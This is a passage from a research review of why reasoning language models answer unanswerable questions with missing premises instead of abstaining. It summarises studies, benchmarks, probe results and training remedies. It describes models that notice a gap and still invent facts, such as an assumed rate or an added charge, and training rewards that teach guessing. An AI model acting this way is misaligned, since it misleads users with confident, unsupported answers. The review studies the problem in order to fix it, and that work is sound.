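which is close to the rate reported for R1, even if R1 never suspected anything. But random flags would first appear around the 16th step on average, not the second. So most of the early suspicion is probably real, though running the same check on intact questions would have shown how often GPT-4o sees doubt where there is none. Later work points the same way. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, also found models that noticed a gap and then answered anyway.

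### How training passes the habit on

Many smaller reasoning models are trained on the output of larger ones, which is called distillation. Fan and colleagues tested whether the habit spreads this way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on 50 of R1's responses to the formulas. Then they gave it GSM8K problems, both intact and with a premise removed.

The model now wrote much longer responses, whether or not a premise was missing, and abstained less often. It also wrote more when a premise was missing than when the problem was intact, a difference it hadn't shown before. Fan and colleagues describe this behavior as contagious.

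The fall in abstention is less surprising than the fact that a model trained on strings of symbols began to overthink word problems about sprints and books. R1 had abstained on only 3 of the 50 formulas (6%), so nearly all the training examples showed a model answering a question that has no answer, and any model trained on them might learn to do the same. The experiment would have been stronger with a second copy of the model trained on 50 of R1's responses to solvable questions. The comparison between s1.1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct partly makes up for this, because s1.1 learned from R1's solutions to ordinary hard problems and its abstention rate also fell steeply.

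Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without a teacher. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models only on answerable problems and rewarded correct answers. They tested each model before and after training on 274 human-checked problems with missing premises. Their score gives the most credit for asking about the missing fact, less for an answer that keeps it as a variable, and the least for declining to answer. By this score, "16*r* + 4 dollars" is a good reply to the payphone question with its first rate missing, whereas Fan and colleagues would count it as a failure.

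| Model | Missing premises, before | Missing premises, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8 | 8.7 | 83.7% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.2 | 5.3 | 88.0% | 94.8% |

Both models got better at solvable problems and much worse at unsolvable ones. The same happened on two other collections of unanswerable math problems, where Qwen3-14B's score fell from 43.9 to 10.4 on one and from 28.1 to 6.2 on the other.

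This is some of the clearest evidence that reasoning training causes the damage, because it follows each model through training instead of comparing models with different histories. But the models had already learned to write reasoning traces before the test began, so it measures only the effect of a further round of reinforcement learning on solvable problems. It doesn't compare reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones or isolate the effect of trace length.

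### What people do with the same questions

Fan and colleagues write that humans are often immune to this kind of overthinking, but they tested no humans. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) recruited 126 people online and analyzed the answers of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person got six questions from a pool of 24 school math and common-sense questions, half of them unanswerable. Participants first chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", then typed an explanation and either the answer or a description of what was missing.

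People recognized unanswerable questions more often than chance, though not always, and on the math problems they were better at recognizing the answerable ones. They spent about the same time on both kinds, but on math they were, if anything, slightly quicker when a premise was missing. That would make sense if people stop looking for a solution once they find that none exists.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested seven reasoning models, from six families and with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from the same two sources. All seven abstained less reliably than the people did. Their traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and the researchers put the probability that they were longer at 85%. That is moderate evidence, and it seems to come from comparing only a few numbers, the models' average lengths. The researchers report lengths for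 four of the smaller models, which averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones.

That is an increase of about 20%, compared with 165% for DeepSeek R1 in the earlier study. The prompt probably explains much of the difference. Tsvilodub and colleagues told the models that information might be missing and, if so, to abstain and stop reasoning as soon as possible. Fan and colleagues gave no such warning. About half of the newer questions also have defects other than a missing number, such as a false assumption or an answer that nobody knows. Even with the warning, a model typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of its trace, then kept writing.

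The comparison with people is rough because response times include typing and aren't measured in the same units as tokens. The participants were also asked to decide whether each question was answerable, after seeing examples of both kinds, which is easier than noticing a missing premise without being told to look for one. The models had a warning in the prompt, so their disadvantage was smaller than it would have been in most studies.

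People and models also tended to make different mistakes. A person who was asked who the prime minister is might name the one in their own country, which is a reasonable guess about what the question means. A model was more likely to assume a typical number, such as the usual number of students on a campus, and calculate with it.

The study also bears on claim (b) because it includes six pairs of reasoning and instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering, a pattern driven by four of the pairs, while the reasoning models were better at answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training causes the difference. But part of the difference could arise because reasoning models get more of the answerable questions right, which widens the gap without any loss in abstention. Other evidence makes their result more convincing. Kirichenko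 and colleagues had tested a much wider range of questions and found that models abstained less after reasoning training, and Tong and colleagues found that the scores themselves fell.

### The models of 2026

Newer models still struggle with questions that lack a premise. Gu and colleagues reported in May 2026 that closed and open models that solved most of the complete problems abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the under-specified ones. These rates are no better than those of GPT-4o and o1 on Fan and colleagues' GSM8K set, though the questions are different.

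For most of the leading commercial models, the best public evidence comes from BullshitBench, Peter Gostev's test of a related defect. Its questions use real technical terms but make no sense. One is about the "fiduciary intensity" of the paragraphs in a board resolution, a quantity that doesn't exist. Unlike the payphone question, which a user could fix by supplying the missing rate, this one can't be fixed by adding information. A good reply to either question still starts by refusing to accept it as written.

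The second version of the test has 100 such questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models grade each response as a clear objection, a partial one or an acceptance of the nonsense. Arena, a company which publishes rankings of language models, reports clear objection rates ranging from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and settings. Claude models took the top 11 places, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 first. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 clearly objected to 78% of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 48%, and DeepSeek V3.2 to 13%.

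The improvement is recent. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that until the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time. Progress has also been uneven, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 37%, 11 points below its predecessor.

GPT-4o's results are a reason not to treat the nonsense questions as a test for missing premises. It objected to 12% of them, but it declined 47% of the GSM8K problems with a premise removed and 96% of the shuffled ones. A missing number in a school problem is probably easier to spot than a fabricated legal concept. It is also easier to object to, because the model can just ask for the number.

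Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't seem to gain an unfair advantage from being one of the three graders. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a blog post that analyzes 8,000 of the published responses, reports that Claude gave Anthropic's models slightly lower scores than the other two graders did, while GPT-5.2 appeared to favor its own company's models. A more serious objection is that the test rewards a way of replying as well as the ability to notice nonsense. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" isn't a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system on it. All three graders counted this as a failure. About 6% of the failed responses explicitly noted a problem in this way, so this way of scoring can't account for most of the differences between companies.

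Claude models also did not always reject false premises in Anthropic's own tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview rejected the false premise in such questions 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

OpenAI has a somewhat different aim for its newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. When it works as a coding agent, it can ask a question and continue with other parts of the task. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions unless the decision is important. This model should still ask for the first rate in the payphone problem, because the total depends on it. But it would lose points on a benchmark that counts every assumption as a failure,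 even for assumptions that many users want it to make.

### Does more effort help a model object?

BullshitBench comes closest to testing ill-posed questions at controlled reasoning lengths, because Gostev ran models at several effort levels where their makers offer them. Arena concludes that more thinking doesn't reliably help, and that it made most model families outside Anthropic worse at detecting such questions. It suggests that models use the extra reasoning to construct an answer rather than to check whether the question makes sense. However, the chart accompanying this point includes only models that got worse.

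Ashita Orbis compared all 25 pairs in which the same model ran with more and with less reasoning. More reasoning helped in 8, hurt in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. Chance could easily produce a split of 8 to 11, but the results do show a pattern by company. On a scale from 0 to 2, reasoning raised the average score of Anthropic's models by 0.04 and lowered OpenAI's by 0.09, Google's by 0.10 and Moonshot's by 0.27. Apart from Moonshot's, these changes are tiny compared with the differences between companies' models. So on nonsense questions, claim (a) may hold for some model families, but it isn't a general rule.

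The blog post attributes the declines to the scoring. Graders have to consider whether the answer outweighs the objection, which counts against long replies, and reasoning made the replies of models other than Claude longer. But it added only 155 characters on average, and a typical reply from these models is about 4,000 characters long. Across the 25 pairs, the change in length accounts for about a seventh of the variation in the change in score. A reply may also be long because the model has accepted the question and tried to answer it.

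One of the blog's examples fits that last explanation. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro opened its reply to a legal question with "There is zero attributable elasticity". With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent" and answered it using theories of cognition, signaling and litigation psychology. Ashita Orbis thinks the second reply shows a deeper understanding that the graders failed to credit. But a user who read that reply would have thought the question made sense.

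## Why does a model that notices the gap still answer?

A model that answers a question with a missing premise may have overlooked the gap, or it may have noticed the gap and answered anyway. Researchers usually blame the second failure on training that rewards definite answers. Good evidence supports this, but training models to reason can't be the only cause, because models that don't write long reasoning traces fail similarly.

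### Overlooking the gap and ignoring it

Gu and colleagues measure failure to detect a defective question separately from failure to abstain. The detection rate is the share of defective questions for which the model notes in its reasoning trace that something is missing or ambiguous. The abstention rate is the share for which it abstains in its final answer. The detection-to-abstention gap is the difference between these rates. Abstention given detection is how often a model abstains once it has noted the problem.

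Qwen3-30B-Thinking noticed the problem in 52.9% of cases and abstained in 21.1%. Five annotators checked 200 abstentions and found that the model had noticed the problem in every one. Gu and colleagues therefore divide 21.1 by 52.9 and calculate that the model abstained in 40% of the cases where it noticed the problem. In the other 60%, it answered anyway.

The same figures, rearranged, show how often each outcome occurred. The last two rows are for the same models after further training.

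| Model | Overlooked the gap | Noticed it but answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, after training | 35.3% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, after training | 30.6% | 5.8% | 63.6% |

Before the further training, both models more often failed to notice the gap than noticed it and answered anyway. Even if Qwen3 had abstained every time it noticed the gap, it would have abstained on only about half of the questions. R1-Distill's 18.6% is the lowest figure that Gu and colleagues report for open and closed models, and the highest is 41.4%.

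The paper calls the further training "plain RL", but unlike the usual kind of reinforcement learning, it included questions with missing premises and rewarded the model for abstaining on them. The paper also gives two detection rates for Qwen3 after this training, 77.8% in the text and 69.4% in the results. The table uses 69.4% because only that figure fits the reported 91.7% rate of abstention when the model detected the gap. If the detection rate were 77.8%, Qwen3 would have noticed the gap but still answered on 14.2% of questions.

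In Li and Gu's results for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, most failures came after the model had identified the problem. A judge model read each question and reasoning trace without seeing the final answer. It counted only explicit statements that something was missing, ambiguous or inconsistent, and found them in 316 of 404 traces (78%). In 135 of those 316 cases (42.7%), Qwen3-4B still gave an unsupported answer. It handled 47% of the 404 questions correctly, so those 135 cases make up about 63% of its failures, compared with 40% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

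The questions may explain much of this difference. Most of Li and Gu's questions are math problems, while Gu and colleagues also include medical cases, where a missing symptom or lab result is probably harder to spot than a missing price. The 42.7% may also overstate how often Qwen3-4B invented a fact, because on 192 of the 404 questions, a reply such as "16*r* + 4 dollars" could count as an unsupported answer.

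### Signals inside the model

Researchers have also looked for signs of the missing premise in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its network computes for each token at each layer. They use a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in a list by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They choose weights that tend to give unanswerable questions a higher total than answerable ones, then test the probe on new questions. The usual score is the probability that a random unanswerable question gets a higher total than a random answerable one. A probe that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

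On Qwen3-4B, Li and Gu's probes averaged 0.957 across the layers and reached 0.973 at the best layer. After a short round of training that made the model abstain much more often, the same probes averaged 0.955. Li and Gu conclude that the model could already recognize missing premises and that the training changed only how it responded to them.

However, the 0.957 comes from activations at the end of the reasoning trace. By then the model has usually written that something is missing, so the probe may just be detecting that statement. The test also had only 84 questions, though the probes did about equally well on a subset of matched complete and incomplete problems.

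A signal that is present before the model writes anything is better evidence of unspoken recognition. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found such a signal in 11 instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They used math and programming questions that break a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but models sometimes answered 0. A simple probe, based on the average difference between possible and impossible questions, scored 0.939 on average.

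Du and Hu also tested whether this signal can affect what a model writes. They added the direction that separates impossible questions from possible ones to the model's activations as it wrote its reply. In the cases with the strongest effects, this changed whether the model treated the question as invalid 33 to 52 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The signal can therefore influence the output, even though the model often answers without acting on it.

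To find out why models still answer, Du and Hu compared the direction that signals an impossible question with the one that leads models to refuse harmful requests. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, and here it averaged 0.087. Du and Hu conclude that the mechanism for refusing harmful requests doesn't respond to the impossibility signal. That isn't very surprising, because a question with an undefined cotangent has little in common with a request for help with a crime. So they also built a direction by comparing replies that pointed out the impossibility with replies that answered anyway. Its cosine with the impossibility signal was 0.40, which suggests a partial connection.

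The separation from safety refusal seems to arise before instruction tuning. In six pairs of models compared before and after tuning, the cosine differed by only 0.037 on average.

No additional fact would make an impossible question answerable, so it differs from a question with a missing premise. Questions whose answer is absent from an accompanying passage are closer to the payphone problem, but Du and Hu make no strong claims about them.

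Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did study questions of that kind in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, along with questions that have no known answer. They examined the scores that ten instruction-tuned models gave to every possible first token of a reply. They subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the highest score among tokens that would begin a definite answer. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time. It was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them.

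The margin is a sum of contributions from many parts of the network, so Nguyen and colleagues could look for the parts that mattered most. These made up about 5% of the network in a typical model. Parts in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and parts in later layers pushed against it, but often too weakly to change the outcome.

One of their own experiments complicates this account, because it suggests that weakness alone doesn't explain why the later parts fail to prevail. Multiplying the output of those parts by as much as 1,000 should have produced more abstentions if they were merely too weak, but it left the rate of unsupported answers largely unchanged. Multiplying the output of the earlier parts by 10, by contrast, almost eliminated false abstention.

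These models were beginning a short reply, so even without thousands of tokens of reasoning, a model can answer a question it has partly recognized as unanswerable. The results don't show whether the same parts of the network determine the outcome when a reasoning model finishes a long trace.

### What happens when the trace is interrupted

A model might answer despite noticing a gap because it assumes the user wants an answer. Some evidence for this is that Qwen3-4B's success rate on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 74.8% when Li and Gu told it in two sentences to answer if it could and abstain if it couldn't.

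Models often answer harder unanswerable problems even when the prompt allows them to abstain. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models competition-style math problems with missing, vague or contradictory information. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved. They abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems, and the larger models generally abstained more often.

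The failures took two forms. Sometimes the model made up the missing information. In a problem about buying an appliance, for example, one model added a $9.99 handling charge that wasn't in the question. In other cases the model never reached an answer within its limit of 10,000 tokens. One problem used the symbol ⊗ for an operation without defining it. The model repeatedly wrote that the definition might be missing, then tried another interpretation.

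Liu and colleagues went back to the failed traces, stopped them at various points and asked the model for an immediate answer. In more than half of the traces that had never reached an answer, the model abstained correctly at one or more of these points. It also did so in a notable share of the traces that had ended in an invented answer, and this share was higher for larger models.

A model that gets many chances to say "I don't know" might say it by luck, so the researchers also asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable. Most of the explanations were correct. But this request reveals that something is wrong with the question, so a model that hadn't noticed a flaw could go looking for one. Making the same request about solvable problems would show how readily these models find flaws that don't exist.

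Probes avoid this difficulty because they don't require a further prompt. Liu and colleagues found that probes became steadily more accurate over the trace, and by the end most were right more than 80% of the time. This suggests that reasoning helps a model recognize that a question is unanswerable, though later activations also reflect what the model has already written. If the model gets better at recognizing the problem but still answers, the cause must lie in how it uses what it has recognized.

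Liu's team suggest that the models lack the confidence to abstain. At the stopping points, models gave "I don't know" a lower probability in traces that ended in failure than in those that ended in abstention. This mostly restates the failure without explaining it, since a model that assigns a low probability to abstaining will seldom abstain.

A model may also have trouble dropping a line of reasoning once it is in the trace. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, using rambling, irrelevant or misleading thoughts. Models were good at identifying most of these thoughts as unhelpful. But when the researchers placed the same thoughts in the models' own traces, the models' answers became much less accurate, and the models tended to continue the irrelevant thoughts. Larger models sometimes recovered less well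 than smaller ones from short irrelevant thoughts, even when told to reconsider their reasoning.

An invented premise could have the same effect. Once a model has written "suppose the first rate is 25 cents", the next step is an easy multiplication, and each later step makes the assumption look more like part of the question. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers inserted those thoughts, while a model invents the payphone rate on its own.

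### Does the model answer a different question?

Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) suggest a rival explanation in *Answering the Wrong Question*. They propose that a model first forms its own interpretation of the user's question and then answers that interpretation. On this account, a model that gives a price for the incomplete payphone call has answered a complete question that the user didn't ask, rather than ignored a gap.

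Their evidence comes from a method for deciding when a model should abstain. They give a model only the reasoning trace and have it reconstruct the question that the trace seems to answer. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original question, the method calls for abstaining. Its decisions were more accurate than those of five other methods in 33 of 36 comparisons across four models and nine datasets. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on UMWP, a set of math word problems that includes unanswerable ones, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the next best method.

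This success doesn't show that the explanation is right. If a model notices that the payphone rate is missing and knowingly makes one up, its trace will contain the invented rate, the reconstructed question probably will too, and the method will recommend abstaining. The method would also recommend abstaining if the model had misread the question from the start. In addition, six of the nine datasets contain only answerable questions, for which the method is meant to predict ordinary mistakes.

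The traces can help separate the two explanations. A model that writes "the first rate is not given" has understood the question well enough to see the problem, as Qwen3-4B did in 316 of Li and Gu's 404 cases. Misreading is a better explanation when the trace never mentions a gap. Gu and colleagues describe a question about the probability that three points are all closer to each other than the radius of a circle. The question omits how the points are chosen. A model without special training quickly assumed a standard setup and began calculating, with little uncertainty about most of its next tokens. Gu's team attribute this to familiarity with similar contest problems.

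The two explanations may therefore apply to different failures. Models may overlook many gaps because they answer a familiar question in place of the real one. This explains less well why they identify other gaps and then ignore them, unless they switch to another question after identifying the gap.

### What reasoning training changes

The evidence that reasoning training makes models worse at abstaining comes largely from comparing reasoning models with the models they were built from. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, but the average drop in abstention of 24% that they report is based on two such pairs: R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Abstention dropped even on math and science questions, the main subjects of the reasoning training.

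Both reasoning models learned from the output of DeepSeek R1, which seldom abstains, so the 24% mostly measures the effect of imitating R1. The comparison doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributes. Fan and colleagues had seen a similar effect after training a small model on just 50 of R1's responses.

Kirichenko and colleagues studied Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. The developers first trained the model on example replies, then on people's preferences between replies, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The first two stages made the model abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question, but the reinforcement learning then made it abstain less.

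For questions with missing context, by contrast, abstention fell sharply in the first stage, when the model learned from example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included too few incomplete questions. If so, a model can learn to answer questions with missing premises before reasoning training starts.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared six pairs of models and concluded that reasoning training widens the gap between how well a model answers and how well it abstains. The gap was larger in the reasoning models by 1.67 in log-odds. Adding 1.67 to the log-odds of an event multiplies its odds (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) by about 5.3.

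A gap of that size could arise in very different ways. Suppose an instruction-tuned model handles 70% of both answerable and unanswerable questions correctly. Its reasoning counterpart would show the full gap if it still got 70% of the answerable questions right but abstained correctly on only 31% of the unanswerable ones. It would also do so if it still abstained correctly on 70% of the unanswerable questions but got 93% of the answerable ones right. In the second case, reasoning training would not have harmed abstention.

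Tsvilodub's team also conclude that reasoning training makes models write more on unanswerable questions, but the evidence for this is thin. Their estimate for the instruction-tuned models is compatible with a difference of more than 700 tokens in either direction, so those models may also write more on unanswerable questions.

### Cutting the same trace short

None of these comparisons shows whether a long trace itself does harm, since the training could change a model's behavior regardless of trace length. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the length separately by interrupting s1.1's reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and making it give a final answer.

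This tests claim (a), that the same model does worse when it reasons longer, by controlling the length of its reasoning. The prompts, unlike those in Gema and colleagues' counting experiments, don't hint that the question is hard.

With more reasoning, s1.1 became more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention rate hardly changed on incomplete problems from GSM8K and fell on UMWP. R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed the same general trend. Raising the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

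The decline on UMWP supports (a), but it may have another cause. A model that has to answer after 512 tokens may say it can't determine the result because it hasn't finished working it out. With more time, it finds a way to produce a number and no longer abstains. If that happened often, the model would also have abstained on solvable problems when its traces were short. Comparing these false abstentions at each length would show how much of the decline came from unfinished work.

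Even so, the results make it unlikely that these models answer incomplete questions because they have too little time to reason. They also fit with what Liu and colleagues found by probing activations. As the trace gets longer, the signs that a question is unanswerable become clearer, but the model doesn't become more likely to abstain.

### Why guessing pays

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) directly measured how reinforcement learning on solvable problems affects abstention. The researchers trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems. Two of the four were instruction-tuned but had no earlier reasoning training, unlike the Qwen3 models in Tong and colleagues' similar experiment. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

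All four models became less likely to say "I don't know" after training. On unanswerable problems from UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of saying so fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at 1% or less. The researchers call this loss the hallucination tax and report that it can exceed 80%.

The models were already poor at abstaining before this training made them worse, so that percentage is relative to low starting rates. A model that went from 10% to 1% would have lost 90% of its abstentions, but only nine percentage points. The study also counted only the exact words "I don't know" in the final answer, so "there is not enough information" would not have counted as an abstention. Some of the decline could therefore reflect a change in wording.

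The model still answers because the reward favors guessing. On a solvable problem, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. With a 10% chance of being right, a model that guesses on 100 problems earns about 10 points, while one that abstains earns none. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guessing model would end up with about −80 points.

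GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, shows how this affects individual replies. The model makes several attempts at one problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation

A positive result makes similar replies more likely, and a negative result makes them less likely. Suppose that two of eight attempts are correct, five are wrong and one is an abstention. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73, while the wrong answers and the abstention all get −0.58. Training therefore discourages the abstention as much as a wrong answer, and encourages only attempts that end in a definite answer. Shi's team used a different algorithm, PPO, but the reward gives the model the same incentive.

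The incentive could also teach a model to disregard its own doubts. If every training problem is solvable, any suspicion that a premise is missing is mistaken. Suppose a model suspects a gap in 1,000 attempts, continues each time and gets 300 right. It earns 300 points, and it would have earned none by stopping. Training then favors traces in which the model expresses the doubt but continues to a correct answer. Expressing the doubt doesn't reduce the reward, which would explain why a model can still notice missing premises while losing the habit of acting on them. This explanation is an inference from the reward, and these experiments did not measure it.

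On this account, the harm comes from what the training rewards rather than from long reasoning itself. This is consistent with Fan and colleagues' test, in which o1, a reasoning model, abstained more often than the instruction-tuned models. If so, most of the harm should disappear when training includes some unanswerable problems and gives a point for abstaining on them. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded abstention on them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable UMWP problems instead of 8%.

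## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

The easiest remedy for missing premises is to tell the model that it may abstain. Training can make models abstain even more often, but they then also decline more questions they could have answered. Irrelevant details are harder to remedy. Prompts gave mixed results, ordinary fine-tuning mostly made models worse, and the best training method so far has brought modest gains.

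### Telling the model that it may abstain

Li and Gu used a two-sentence prompt that allows a model to abstain but doesn't reveal whether the question is answerable. The prompt raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on unanswerable questions from 47.0% to 74.8% and shortened the model's average trace on them from 4,524 tokens to 1,647. Accuracy on answerable questions fell only slightly, from 90.6% to 90.3%, and the model declined 2 of the 340 answerable questions, up from none.

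Gu and colleagues used a longer prompt that tells the model to check for missing information first and, if nothing is missing, to answer in as few tokens as possible. It raised abstention from 21.1% to 65.8% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and from 18.6% to 52.7% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The prompt did at least as well as reinforcement learning on a mix of complete and incomplete problems, which took hours on eight GPUs and brought the same two models to 63.6% and 52.7%.

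Even with prompts, models still fail on many questions. Qwen3-4B mishandled a quarter of the unanswerable questions, and the models Liu and colleagues tested often failed on harder ones despite a similar prompt. Developers also have to send the instruction with every question.

### Training on one unanswerable problem

Li and Gu's training method, AbstentionOPSD, makes a model behave as if the two-sentence prompt were always there. The model learns from a frozen copy of itself that has the prompt:

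1. Without the prompt, the model writes 32 responses to the payphone question with its first rate missing.
2. The prompted copy reads each response and, at every token, assigns a probability to each possible next token.
3. Training moves the model's own probabilities closer to those of the copy.

The researchers repeat this ten times, with new responses each time. Nobody supplies an answer or labels the question as unanswerable.

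The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the average over all tokens in a response of

Σ *p*(*v*) log (*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)),

where the sum runs over every possible next token *v*, *p* is the model's probability for that token and *q* is the prompted copy's. Suppose the trace has just noted that the first rate is missing, and there are only two ways to continue. The model gives 80% to assuming a rate and 20% to stopping, while the copy gives 30% and 70%. The sum is then 0.8 log (0.8/0.3) + 0.2 log (0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. In the middle of a multiplication, the model and the copy agree and the sum is close to zero. Training therefore acts mainly at the points where the prompt would have changed what the model did next. On the payphone question the average started at only 0.043, because such points are rare.

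| Model | Remedy | Correct, unanswerable | Correct, answerable | False abstention | Tokens, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | none | 53.5% | 84.7% | 0.3% | 4,420 |
| | prompt | 69.6% | 82.6% | 0.6% | 2,133 |
| | one-problem training | 64.1% | 83.8% | 0.3% | 2,523 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% | 4,524 |
| | prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% | 1,647 |
| | one-problem training | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% | 2,117 |
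| Qwen3-8B | none | 47.8% | 92.1% | 0.0% | 4,625 |
| | prompt | 78.7% | 90.0% | 0.0% | 1,563 |
| | one-problem training | 85.9% | 89.1% | 2.6% | 1,604 |

One test question gives the price of physical therapy as $125 an hour for six weeks, but not the number or length of the sessions. Qwen3-4B identified the omission both before and after training. Before training, it assumed one hour a week and answered $750. Afterwards, it considered the same assumption, rejected it because the question didn't state it, and abstained, using half as many tokens. Among all test questions where the model identified a gap, the share it answered anyway fell from 42.7% to 4.5%.

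After training, the two larger models abstained more than the prompted copy they learned from, probably because the only training problem was one they should decline, so no training example encouraged them to answer. That would also explain the false abstentions. The smallest model did worse with training than with the prompt, although its overall accuracy was higher after four rounds than after ten.

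The payphone problem was also an unusually good choice. Li and Gu ranked 599 unanswerable problems by how much the model and the prompted copy disagreed at the start, then trained Qwen3-4B separately on six. Training on any of the two from the top or the two from the middle gave an overall accuracy of 81.7% to 83.9%, compared with 86.6% for the payphone problem and 81.9% for the prompt alone. False abstention reached 6.8%. Training on either of the two from the bottom had almost no effect. The payphone problem ranked 541st, so a developer who followed the ranking would have passed over it and should expect results close to the prompt's.

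Among the other training texts, a short puzzle about the hidden cause of an unnamed event raised false abstention to 7.6%. A request to answer "a general question", with no question attached, raised correct handling of unanswerable questions to 76.2% with only 0.6% false abstention. Training once through 672 unanswerable problems raised correct handling to 83.4% with 1.2% false abstention. The payphone problem produced slightly more correct abstentions but more than twice as many false ones, so training on a single example saves data but doesn't give the best balance.

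The method also depends on the model already responding to the prompt, since the prompted copy provides the only guidance. Li and Gu found that longer training increased false abstention on graduate-level science questions, where a gap in the model's knowledge can look like a missing premise.

### Deciding whether a question is answerable before solving it

In Gu and colleagues' Judge-Then-Solve, the model judges whether a question can be answered before trying to solve it. It states what the question gives and asks for, checks for anything missing, and then gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning and explain what is missing.

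In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the model must work out how many slices are left. The model's check shows that the question never gives the total number of slices. The answer would be 3 if the pizza had 12 slices and 8 if it had 24.

The model first learns the format from 1,091 responses written by GPT-5.2. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that has four parts:

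- 1 point for following the format.
- 1 point if the final reply matches the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right.
- 1 point for abstaining when a premise is missing or for solving a solvable problem, nothing for a wrong or unsupported answer, and −1 for abstaining on a solvable problem.
- Up to 0.1 points either way for length, only after a failure. This part favors shorter responses when the model should have abstained and longer ones when it failed to solve a solvable problem.

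Leaving out the small length term, a response with the right format and a matching verdict earns these totals:

| Reply | Premise missing | Solvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 3 | 1 |
| Answers correctly | – | 3 |
| Gives a wrong or unsupported answer | 2 | 2 |

These totals determine how sure the model should be before it abstains. Let *s* be the probability that a problem is solvable, and suppose the model solves 90% of solvable problems. Answering scores an average of 2 + 0.9*s* and abstaining an average of 3 − 2*s*, so abstaining is better only when *s* is below 1/2.9, or about 34%. Without the −1 penalty, the threshold would be 53%. With the penalty, the model learns to abstain only when it is at least about two-thirds sure that something is missing.

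The next table compares the final models with the alternatives. "Same training, no verdict" means the model also had a first stage of imitation and the length term, but didn't have to give a verdict first.

| Model | Method | Abstains, premise missing | False abstention | Accuracy when it answers a solvable problem | Tokens, premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | none | 18.6% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 2,606 |
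| | prompt | 52.7% | 0.4% | 89.1% | 715 |
| | same training, no verdict | 61.1% | 2.3% | 91.8% | 800 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 7.6% | 86.8% | 349 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | none | 21.1% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 2,839 |
| | prompt | 65.8% | 1.2% | 94.0% | 960 |
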